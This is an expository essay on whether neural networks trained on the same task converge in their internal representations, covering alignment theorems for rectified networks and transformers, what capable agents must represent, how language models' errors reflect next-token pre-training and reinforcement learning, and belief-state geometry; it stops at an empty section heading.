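Tests under new conditions can expose internal differences that an ordinary test score does not show. If two networks respond differently to pixelated images, they compute different functions, so their internals must differ in a way that affects behaviour. Agreement on those images is weaker evidence, because the networks could still differ on other inputs or reach the same answers by different methods. Researchers can also train networks to perform well on altered images. This behavioural constraint rules out some unwanted solutions, but networks that satisfy it can still behave differently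 in situations it does not cover.

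## Can convergence be proved?

Researchers have proved that two networks must be alike under certain conditions, but nobody has shown that trained networks meet those conditions. Yamins and Aran Nayebi, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, give two proofs in *Contravariance Theory*. The first shows that if a linear map matches two networks in two successive layers, their individual units must match as well. The second starts from a match in the last layer alone and works backwards. Other theorems, about what any capable agent must represent, need weaker assumptions but reveal less about the units.

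### Used units and a measure of difficulty

Both proofs concern the weighted sums z that a layer computes before its activation function. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if one affine map turns A's sums into B's:

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a, for every input x in the task.

The matrix T must keep different patterns different. The networks are strongly aligned if each distinct unit j in A also has its own partner i in B, with

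z_B,i(x) = α z_A,j(x) for some number α ≠ 0.

A rectified unit is "used" if some of the task's inputs make its sum positive and others make it negative, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A unit contributes nothing if its sum is never positive, and a linear connection could replace it if its sum is never negative, because it then passes the sum on unchanged.

The difficulty of a task, m, is the smallest number of units that a network of the chosen architecture must use in a given layer to do the task to the required standard. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has to produce a ramp, which is 0 when x is below 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The ramp bends twice and each rectified unit adds one bend, so m is 2. One solution is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

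This measure agrees with Cao and Yamins's nested definition wherever both apply. If two tasks have the same inputs and every solution to the first also solves the second, the first task's m is at least as large as the second's. A stricter standard of performance can also raise m but never lower it.

### Why a linear map cannot hide a bend

Suppose a layer in A has two rectified units, with sums z₁ and z₂, while B's units have the sums z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The two networks are weakly aligned at this point. On a plane with axes z₁ and z₂, each unit's output is zero on one side of a line and slopes upward on the other. Anything the next layer computes from A's units can therefore bend only along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and anything it computes from B's units can bend only along the diagonals.

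When z₂ is fixed at 1 and z₁ goes from −1 to 1, A's first unit outputs 0 until z₁ reaches 0 and then rises, while its second unit stays at 1. If the next layer adds them, the sum stays at 1 for the first half of the path and then rises to 2. On the same path, B's first unit outputs z₁ + 1 and its second outputs 0, so any weighted sum of them in the next layer is a straight line.

To match the two networks in the next layer, a linear map would have to straighten A's bend. It cannot, because it multiplies the change in slope at the bend by a matrix that never turns a nonzero change into zero. A and B are therefore not weakly aligned in the next layer.

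So if networks A and B are weakly aligned in both layers, B must bend along the same lines as A. Two linear functions that are zero along the same line are multiples of each other, so B must have one unit whose sum is a multiple of z₁ and another whose sum is a multiple of z₂, which is strong alignment. This argument also gives a good reason for the privileged axes that researchers find in trained networks. The activation function acts on one unit at a time, so rotating a layer's activity beforehand changes what the next layer can compute.

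The first theorem extends this to any number of units. Every used unit in A has its own partner in B, and a network that does the task must use at least m units. In a layer with d units,

share of A's units with a partner ≥ m/d.

If the layer has 512 units and the task requires at least 384 of them to be used, at least 75% of A's units have partners. The other 128 may or may not have partners.

Measuring m is difficult. Yamins and Nayebi suggest narrowing or pruning layers and retraining the network. If a network with 300 units succeeds, m is at most 300. But the guarantee requires a lower bound on m, and failing to train a smaller network doesn't prove that no smaller network could succeed. A researcher could avoid this problem by counting the units that A uses, since the theorem covers all of them. But that count would describe only one network and would no longer connect the match to the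 difficulty of the task.

Real networks are never exactly aligned, so there is also an approximate version. If ω₁ and ω₂ are the mismatches in the two layers and W is B's matrix of weights between them, the number of required units without a good partner is at most

(‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / κ².

The constant κ depends on how close the match must be. The proof shows that κ is positive if the weights stay within some fixed limit, but does not give its value. The units must therefore match once the mismatches are small enough, but nobody knows how small that is.

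### How alignment spreads backwards

The first theorem assumes that two successive layers already match, and the second is meant to explain why they would. Yamins and Nayebi had long suspected that the second theorem was true and found the key steps of the proof with help from ChatGPT-5.5-Pro.

Suppose networks A and B each have a single hidden layer, A computes max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), and B has the same output for every x. The slope of this output is 0 below x = 0, 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and 2 above x = 1, so B's units must together produce the same two bends. If B has two units, they can differ from A's only in order and scale, as in ½ max(0, 2x) + max(0, x − 1).

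In a deep network, each unit's sum is a function of the original input made up of many linear pieces. A bend in one region of the input space identifies the sum only in that region. The proof therefore requires each unit to have bends in enough regions to determine the whole function. It also requires all the bends of one unit in A to match the same unit in B. Under these conditions, a linear match in the last layer forces the units in the layer before it to match, up to order and positive rescaling. The argument then repeats from those matched units, layer by layer, back through the network. The paper calls this "zippering", after the pattern that Thobani and colleagues observed in trained copies of an image network.

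The networks also have to be minimal. Every unit must produce a bend that is detectable on the task's inputs and that no other unit in the layer shares, and no group of units may cancel out. This excludes the kind of extra unit that Theiss and colleagues used to change a network's geometry. For example, adding two units to B that both have the sum x − 3, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, would not affect its output.

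Minimality also excludes layers that only copy their input. Since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), two units can pass a number on unchanged. Two networks could then produce the same outputs with different layers. One could compute the result in its first layer and copy it through the second, while the other copied its input through the first layer and computed the result in the second.

A layer of 512 units can count as "minimal" even if three could do the task, as long as each of the 512 has a visible bend of its own. *Contravariance Theory* proves that if at least one setting of the weights satisfies this condition, almost all settings do. The difficulty m does not appear in the second theorem, which is closer to earlier work on when a network's output determines its weights than to the claim that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

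The difficulty of the task still matters indirectly. Two large networks trained on an easy task will usually have spare units with bends in different places, so their last layers can't match exactly, although they may come very close. Whether the theorem applies to them depends on how much error it allows.

### Exceptional cases

The proof allows for exceptions, which occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights. The ramp is one of them, because

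max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) = 1 + max(0, −x) − max(0, 1 − x).

Each side describes a network with two hidden units, the fewest that can produce a ramp, and the two networks give the same output for every x. But each unit in the second network outputs zero where its counterpart in the first is active. The theorem does not cover this pair because the weighted total of the units' sums, using their outgoing connections as weights, is constant, since x − (x − 1) = 1.

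Weights chosen at random would have zero probability of hitting such a case. But the task of producing a ramp leads any successfully trained two-unit network to an exceptional case or very close to one. Applying the theorem to trained networks therefore requires assuming that training does not favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge this assumption and see no immediate reason to doubt it, but they leave the question to future work. There is some reason for doubt, since gradient descent strongly favours some solutions over others. In Qian and Pehlevan's linear memory networks, for example, it gathered the weights into a single pattern.

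### How much error does the guarantee tolerate?

The second theorem also has an approximate version. For rectified units whose sums are rescaled to size 1,

share of matched units ≥ 1 − e² (L₁L₂…)² / [(1 − θ)² d].

Here e is the mismatch in the last layer, d is the number of units in the earlier layer, and each L is the largest factor by which one step backwards can multiply the mismatch. θ is the threshold for a match. With θ = 0.9, two units of equal size match if the difference between them is no more than 20% of that size.

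Suppose the earlier layer has 512 units and is three steps back, and each step can double the mismatch. Then 90% of the units are guaranteed to match only if the last-layer error is below about 0.09. At an error of 0.2, the guarantee falls to 50%, and above about 0.28, no matches are guaranteed. With ten steps, the error would have to be below 0.0007 to guarantee 90%.

These limits are stricter than they look, because e is the error of the whole layer. If the last layer has 1,000 outputs, a total error of 0.09 allows a typical error of only about 0.003 per output. The error also has to be below certain thresholds, but the paper does not calculate them or give values of L for real networks.

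Spare capacity is likely to make L large. L is inversely proportional to σ, which measures how much the layer's output changes under the small weight change that affects it least. If a network has many nearly redundant units, some changes to its weights will barely affect the output, so σ will be tiny. Two such networks can agree closely in their last layers and still have very different units. A hard task leaves fewer spare units, which may keep L smaller, but nobody has measured this.

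The guarantee weakens with distance from the last layer. Yet Kapoor and colleagues found that trained vision networks match each other best in their early layers, and *Contravariance Theory* cites evidence that networks converge from the bottom up during training. Neither finding contradicts the theorem, which guarantees only a minimum level of matching. But they suggest that early layers match for some other reason, such as the statistics of the images or the architecture.

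### Does equal performance align the last layer?

Yamins and Nayebi describe task performance as the loosest way to compare networks, and conclude that on hard tasks it forces the strictest kind of match. But the theorem assumes a linear match in the last layer, which equal performance provides for only some tasks.

When a task specifies the exact value of every output, as in producing a sine wave, two networks that both do it almost perfectly must have almost the same output. Classification accuracy, however, depends only on which category gets the highest score. If one network gives a photograph of a dog scores of 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "car", and another gives it 5, 0 and 2, both are right. Over many photographs, the two sets of scores need not be related by any linear map.

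The clock and pizza networks for modular addition show how this can happen. Both can answer every question correctly, but the clock network's scores depend only on the sum of a and b, while an ideal pizza network's scores also depend on how far apart a and b are. Two questions with the same sum can therefore have identical scores in the clock network and different scores in the pizza network. This means no map can turn the clock's scores into the pizza's, and the theorem does not apply to the two networks.

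A task that requires accurate probabilities comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. If two networks give exactly the same probability to every category, their scores for each input can differ only by a constant added to all of them. Tasks that grade answers more finely do more to align the last layer.

For brains, the gap between the theorem and the evidence is much larger. The best image networks miss roughly half the explainable variance in monkey IT. If a layer had 512 units of size 1 and a linear fit missed half the variance of each, the total error would be about 16, more than 50 times the error at which the guarantee in the earlier example disappears. *Contravariance Theory* calls convergence between networks and brains probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. The theorems do not yet support that conclusion for any brain area researchers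 have recorded, even if the assumptions about minimality and learning are right.

### How much of a layer does a real task need?

The first theorem is informative only if m is a large part of the layer's width. Modern networks have far more weights than they seem to need, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that this doesn't imply m is small, because m should be compared with the number of units in a layer, not the number of weights. A network can have many equivalent settings of its weights and still use nearly every unit.

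They suspect that m/d is often moderate or high. Image networks have fairly narrow layers compared with the variety of things in ImageNet. One common vision transformer, for example, represents each image patch with 768 numbers and has 3,072 units in each feedforward hidden layer. Language models have to predict text of every kind. Larger models keep making better predictions when researchers also give them more data and computing power, so the added units must be useful.

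The argument from larger models is the strongest of these, but it shows only that reaching a lower error takes more units, not that a particular network needs most of its units to reach the error it has. The compact models of monkey V4 are also evidence of considerable slack, since they were about as accurate as a far larger network. This evidence is not conclusive, because having fewer parameters is not the same as using fewer units, but it is hard to reconcile with a network that needs nearly all its units. Yamins and Nayebi also speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy, but nobody has tested this in the sense that the theorem requires.

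Convergence could be tested indirectly. If hard tasks fix the units but not how many copies of each a network has, regression scores should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA scores do, at least among networks that perform well. An earlier comparison found that regression did worse than CKA, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the many untrained and low-performing networks it included. Repeating the comparison with only high-performing networks would show whether they are right.

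### Which parts of a transformer should match?

A transformer has three kinds of component, and the theorems treat them differently. The residual stream is a running total that passes through the whole network. Attention heads read from it, move information between positions in the input, and add their results back. Feedforward parts, often called MLPs, read from it, pass what they read through a layer of ordinary units, and add the output to the stream.

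The units inside an MLP can match one to one, for the same reason as in a simpler network, but attention heads can match only as wholes. A head determines where it attends by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every product the same, and so do many more complicated changes. The individual queries and keys are therefore arbitrary, and two networks can share only where a head attends and what it adds to the stream. The guaranteed share of heads with partners is the number of heads the task requires divided by the number in the block, so if a task needs at least 9 of 12 heads, at least 75% should have partners. This assumes that no group of heads in one network divides up the job of a single head in the other.

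The residual streams of two idealised transformers can match only up to a linear map, because rotating a stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it leaves the network's function unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special meaning.

Kapoor and colleagues found little sign of matching units in vision transformers, which seems to go against the theory. *Contravariance Theory* attributes this result to their comparing the residual stream, and predicts that the same tests would succeed inside the MLPs. Researchers could check this prediction with existing networks.

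Real transformers also rescale the stream before each part reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Yamins and Nayebi found that, because of this step, two networks' outputs can agree even when no linear map relates their inputs. They prove that such cases are exceptional, under conditions similar to those for ordinary networks. The guarantee for transformers therefore depends on the same untested assumption about where training leads.

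A further theorem deals with networks of different depths by allowing a unit's partner to be in any of several nearby layers. This fits the finding that a deeper network often spreads the same stages of processing over more layers. The theorem requires a single unit in the other network to reproduce all the bends of the original unit, so it does not apply if several units reproduce them together.

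### What must a capable agent represent?

A second group of theorems starts from an agent's choices and does not require any layers to match. The agent's regret in an environment is the share of the best possible success rate that it fails to achieve. If the best strategy succeeds 80% of the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, its regret is 25%.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent are enough to work out a model of how actions affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals. Both assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that it always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that its regret is low even in the worst case. *General Agents Contain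 World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended this work to agents that do not see the full state, but still required the goals to be fully observable.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions further. The agent may choose at random, and only its average regret has to be low. The proof turns predictions into bets. Suppose that an action in some state leads to a particular next state 30% of the time. Before making 100 attempts, the agent has to bet on whether it will reach that next state at most k times or more than k times. A good agent bets on "more than k" for every k from 0 to 29 and on "at most k" from 30 upwards. The point where it switches reveals what it expects, even if it never states a probability. Nayebi's formula counts the 30 bets on "more than k", subtracts ½ and divides by 100, which gives an estimated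 probability of 0.295.

Such bets on every combination of state, action and next state make up the whole test. With ten states, four actions and 100 attempts, that is about 40,000 goals. The average error of the estimated probabilities is at most about

1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of attempts in each bet. (Nayebi's theorem allows a range of constants, and these are for one choice.) With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the error is at most about 0.05. With a single attempt, the agent only has to know which outcome is more likely, so success reveals very little.

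An agent that can't see everything needs a memory. Suppose two different histories end with the same observation, and an event has a 90% chance after the first and a 10% chance after the second. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way, or choose its bet at random with the same odds. Averaged over the two histories, it wins half its bets whatever it does, while an agent that could tell them apart would win 90%. Its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%. If such cases make up a tenth of the test, its overall regret is at least 4.4%. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes at least some of these histories.

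A simple yes-or-no bet still reveals little about the agent's confidence, since the best choice is the same whether the event has a 60% or a 90% chance. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows how likely the agent thinks the event is.

These theorems apply only to what the tasks test, so an agent may ignore any difference that never affects a bet. They also don't cover what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, two machines could each have two buttons, a lamp and a hidden coin toss. In the first machine, either button lights the lamp if the coin lands heads. In the second, the first button lights it on heads and the second button lights it on tails. Each button lights the lamp half the time in both machines, so an agent could predict the odds perfectly without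 knowing which machine it had. But if someone pressed the first button and the lamp lit, pressing the other button instead would have lit it in the first machine but not in the second.

| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Low regret in the worst case, with everything visible and no random choices | The agent's choices determine an approximate model of the effects of its actions | Few real agents come close to this level of competence |
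| Richens and colleagues | The same, across a wide range of goals | The choices determine approximate probabilities of moving from one state to another | Does not cover agents with a partial view |
| Nayebi | Low average regret on a specified set of bets | The agent must distinguish situations that call for different confident bets | Covers only what the bets test |

The result about memory has an advantage over the theorems in *Contravariance Theory* for explaining a network by its constraints, because it doesn't require a match between layers, unmeasured constants or the assumption that training avoids exceptional cases. Adding more kinds of bet to the test can only add to the distinctions that a perfect agent has to make, much as a harder task can only add to the features that all its solutions share.

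Nayebi also proves a form of convergence. If two agents' regret on the same bets approaches zero, and neither agent's memory makes distinctions that the bets don't require, their memory states correspond one to one. This minimality is again an assumption, and an agent that remembers irrelevant details would not satisfy it. The correspondence can also be arbitrary. Suppose the bets require an agent to distinguish four situations, and one agent stores them as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 while another stores them as 2, 4, 1 and 3. A lookup table translates perfectly between the two memories, but their correlation is zero, so a linear regression of one on the other would explain none of the variance.

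## What do constraints predict about language models?

The constraints on a language model predict which questions it will get wrong more often and what it must keep track of as it reads. A large language model is a transformer that first goes through pre-training, a long phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the internet. Researchers derived both kinds of prediction from this one task, and experiments have largely supported them. Most current models then go through reinforcement learning, which changes what the model has to do and weakens some of these effects.

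### Reasoning from next-word prediction

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, proposed studying language models through the problem that shaped them, which consists of the training task, the training text and the architecture. They compare this with explaining why Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year, remembers places better than its relative the scrub jay. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes this approach as a computational-level analysis, Marr's term for asking what a system computes and why.

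The argument uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, the most probable output is the one with the largest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how common the output is as a piece of text, whatever the question. Suppose the task is to decode a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Only one sentence could have produced the message, so the first factor should be zero for all the others and the second should not matter. But a trained network estimates the first factor imperfectly and will usually give some wrong sentences a value above zero.

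For example, suppose a model is decoding a message, and the correct sentence contains the unlikely word "chanted" where "changed" would be more usual. If the model's estimates make the coded message 20 times as likely given the "chanted" sentence, but the "changed" sentence is 100 times as common, the wrong answer comes out five times as probable as the right one. GPT-4 made this substitution in one of the tests.

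McCoy and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Models should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text. They should also do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, because they have seen fewer examples from which to estimate the first factor. Improbable inputs should reduce performance less than improbable answers do, since networks often perform well on new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

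### The first results

The published version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested five models of the time on 11 tasks. To vary the probability of the text, the researchers took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the result. These were GPT-4's scores on some of the tasks:

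| Task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | Answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | Input | 21% | 11% |

Shift ciphers give the clearest evidence about rare tasks. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, and 13 is common because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of those shifts, but under 3% with any other shift. We would expect a person who could decode a shift of 13 to also decode a shift of 12. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but its accuracy was still highest at 13.

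The errors also fit the argument. Given a message with a shift of 10, GPT-4 once answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. If a model can barely decode the message, the first factor is nearly the same for every sentence, so the answer depends on how common each sentence is.

Input probability had little effect on most tasks. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out from the name and must have seen. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports a broader effect, in which rewording a question in more common language improves results in mathematics and translation. Its theorems show only that, under certain assumptions, a model predicts common wording better. *Adam's Law* treats the link between better prediction and better answers as a hypothesis.

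McCoy and colleagues claim only that some questions are harder than others for these models, not that the models cannot answer them. They also concede that any system that models text would probably favour high-probability text, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that the training text matters, but weaker evidence that next-word prediction in particular does. Separating the two effects would require training models on the same text with a different objective.

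### Does knowing the rule help?

A model might fail on improbable answers because it hasn't learned the rule, or because it has learned the rule but its output is still biased toward common text. Musawi and Lu (2025) provide some evidence for the second explanation in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. At the end of 2024, they tested GPT-4o on 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words, all encoded with a Caesar cipher. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. The other models they tested got almost nothing right.

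In another condition, GPT-4o had to write out the table of letter substitutions before answering. Its tables were almost always correct, but with a shift of 3 it got only 6% of the nonsense texts right across encoding and decoding, so it evidently failed to apply the rule it had written out. Musawi and Lu suspect that the model had memorised the coded forms of common words. That is compatible with the Bayesian argument, but nonsense words also break into unusual tokens, which may also cause errors. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing replacement words with the same number of tokens as the originals.

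In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) removed the evidence from the task by giving three small models random strings of letters and asking which shift had produced each one. All 26 shifts, including zero, were equally plausible, so an unbiased model would give each a probability of about 3.8%. For each prompt, they compared the log-probabilities of the possible answers, then estimated the single set of preferences that best fitted all the prompts.

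All the models were biased. One version of Google's Gemma 3 strongly favoured a single small shift, while Meta's Llama 3.2 favoured a wider range of shifts, including larger ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Gemma's preference may come from the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. A general preference for small numbers could produce much the same result, and asking the models to pick a number in an unrelated task would help distinguish the two explanations.

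### What reinforcement learning changes

Pre-training charges the model −log P for each token, where P is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The lowest possible charge goes to a model whose probabilities match those of the text, including the text's mistakes. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers sets a different requirement. The model produces several responses, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular versions of this procedure all push up some increasing function of

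P(correct answer | question).

Suppose a correct answer has two acceptable wordings, and people use the first nine times as often as the second. Pre-training requires the model to reproduce that ratio. Reinforcement learning of this kind requires only that wrong answers become rare, whatever the ratio between the two wordings. The new behavioural constraint is therefore stricter about correctness but looser about wording. Since neither task includes the other, Cao and Yamins's definition doesn't determine which is harder.

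Pre-training still affects the result, because reinforcement learning starts from the pre-trained model and learns from that model's responses. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a batch of 64 responses has about a 47% chance of including a correct one. If it answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.6%, so almost every batch contains nothing to reinforce. The effects of pre-training should therefore last longest on the questions that the pre-trained model answered correctly least often.

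McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps before answering. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4 across this range, but the gap in percentage points between probable and improbable answers had not closed. It also generated more reasoning tokens for improbable answers on all four tasks where the paper compared token counts.

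The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, perhaps because both had become too easy. The researchers therefore made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", and o1 then did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9% against 100%), but used far more reasoning tokens to do so.

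McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effects remained. The model may favour probable text while writing out its reasoning, or it may favour lines of reasoning that lead to probable answers. They couldn't test either explanation because OpenAI did not reveal o1's reasoning. They also couldn't compare o1 with the same model before reinforcement learning, which would have shown directly what that training changed.

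### Rare programming languages

Two studies from 2026 looked for the effect of rare tasks in much stronger models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 programming problems in five obscure languages. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has 340 to more than 60,000 times as many projects tagged with Python as with each of these languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the best score in the obscure languages was 11%. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised the average score in those languages by less than one percentage point.

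This comparison separates the effect of rarity from that of difficulty less well than the one between shifts of 12 and 13, because the obscure languages are also difficult by design. Brainfuck, for instance, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems in four of those languages, but let them run code, edit files and try repeatedly. With these tools, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average, so the languages' rarity had not made the task impossible. It solved every problem in Whitespace, where it had solved none without the tools.

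On Brainfuck problems, the strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for generating the code, so the advantage came from using a familiar language.

This would be expected if rare tasks are still harder for these models, since they turned a rare task into a common one. But it is not strong evidence, because a human programmer would also find it easier to write a generator for long Brainfuck programs than to write them by hand. The generator can name memory cells and reuse code.

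### Unusual wording after pre-training

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that most of the leading models use unusually rare phrases, though one might expect unusually common ones. It compared their writing with paraphrases made by translating the text into another language and back. Rare word sequences, including pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in the reference text, were more common in the original writing.

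The effect was small or absent in the Llama models and in the pre-trained base version of Olmo, an openly documented model. It was as large in Olmo Think, the version trained to reason, as in the leading models. Something after pre-training therefore seems to push the wording away from common text. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since a reward for correctness doesn't require ordinary wording, but Olmo Think also differs from the base model in other ways.

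This limits what one can infer from pre-training alone, because later training can reverse a tendency in a model's style while an older tendency in its errors remains. It does not contradict the finding about ciphers, which concerns mistakes on questions with one correct answer.

### What a perfect predictor must keep track of

We can also use the same task to predict something about a model's internals. Suppose a hidden process produces a sequence of tokens, and a network receives only the tokens. To predict them as well as possible, the network needs to compute how probable each hidden state is, given the tokens so far.

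*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-state process. In the state Zero, it produces a 0 and moves to One. In One, it produces a 1 and moves to Random. In Random, it produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to Zero. The sequence therefore repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit.

Someone who starts watching at an arbitrary moment should give each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1:

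| State before the token | Probability | Chance of producing a 1 | Product | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | None |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Random |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by that total gives a probability of 2/3 that the process is now in Random and 1/3 that it is in Zero. In general, if η lists the current probabilities and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of producing token x while moving from each state to each other state, the new probabilities are

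η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾.

If the next token is a 0, the same calculation gives Zero and One a probability of 1/2 each. An observer who had seen 0 and then 1 would be certain that the state was Random. Both observers should give 0 and 1 equal chances of being the next token. But the second observer knows that the token after that will be a 0, while the first should give a 0 there a chance of only 1/4. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token could not distinguish these two cases and would make worse predictions later. Nayebi's theorem about memory rests on similar reasoning.

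### Finding the probabilities in a transformer

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on tokens from this process. They then used linear regression to predict each point from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal.

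The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the points among the sequences, the regression placed everything near the centre of the triangle, which shows that it could not produce the fractal from arbitrary activity.

Mess3 is a fairly weak test, however, because its next-token probabilities already preserve the distances between the points, so a network that predicts the next token well must hold much of this geometry near its output. The second process produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It is more informative because an ideal observer can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

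In the transformer trained on this process, the distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for most of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them (R² = 0.95). Distances between next-token predictions accounted for much less (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that it needed only for later predictions. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

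The task requires the information but does not require the network to store it linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second process perfectly, although linear regression does not recover the beliefs from its activity. The linear arrangement in trained transformers must therefore come from something besides the task, probably training bias.

Even the information is strictly necessary only in a recurrent network, which has to carry everything forward in its current state. A transformer can attend to all the earlier tokens, so the corresponding claim for transformers is a well-supported hypothesis, not a theorem. The experiments also did not show that the transformers use these representations to make their predictions.

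The architecture should also affect how a network computes the probabilities. The exact rule for updating them processes tokens one at a time, while attention processes all earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai, 2025) found that the first attention layer in small transformers carries out a restricted, parallel version of the update, which later layers refine. The task and the architecture together predicted more of the internals than the task alone.

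These processes have three to five states and two or three tokens, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The number of hidden states behind real text would far exceed the size of any residual stream, so a language model can keep at most a compressed version of the ideal beliefs. The theory does not yet predict what the model will discard. It is easier to see what a model must compute for a narrow task. For example, the circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers has to recover which type of mark opened the string.

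### Convergence without a shared task

Language models might also come to resemble networks trained for very different tasks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, even text and images, are converging on the same representation because all their data come from one world. For example, a caption and a photograph of a dog on a beach both record the same scene. If dogs and beaches often occur together, both kinds of data reflect that pattern.

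The contravariance principle differs from the Platonic hypothesis because it compares solutions to the same task in an architecture of fixed size. Predicting captions and recognising photographs are different tasks, so the principle alone gives no reason to expect networks trained on them to learn similar representations. The Platonic hypothesis also predicts that networks will converge as they grow, partly because larger networks are more likely to be able to express the shared representation. Huh and colleagues cite the contravariance principle to support one step in their argument, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

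Either claim could be true without the other. Two copies of a language model might agree closely because they learned the same task from the same text, yet have little in common with any image network. Or text and image networks might share a rough map of which things are similar, even if networks trained on the same text store the details in many different ways.

To test their hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used pictures with matching captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the picture in an image network and the ten nearest neighbours of the caption in a language model, and measured the overlap. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for roughly 1,000 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score is noise or an important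 difference.

Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris (2025) offer stronger evidence of shared structure among text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Text-embedding models turn each passage into a list of numbers. They learned to translate one model's lists into another's without having any passage's list from both models, which would be impossible if the two sets of lists had no structure in common. But all of these models learned from text, so the result does not show that text and images lead to the same representation.

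The choice of measure matters here, as it does for vision networks. Standard CKA is biased, so a rise in similarity among larger networks may partly reflect their size. Nearest-neighbour measures avoid some problems of scale but show only which items are close together. Two networks could have the same nearest neighbours for every item and still use the information differently.

### Matching layers across language models

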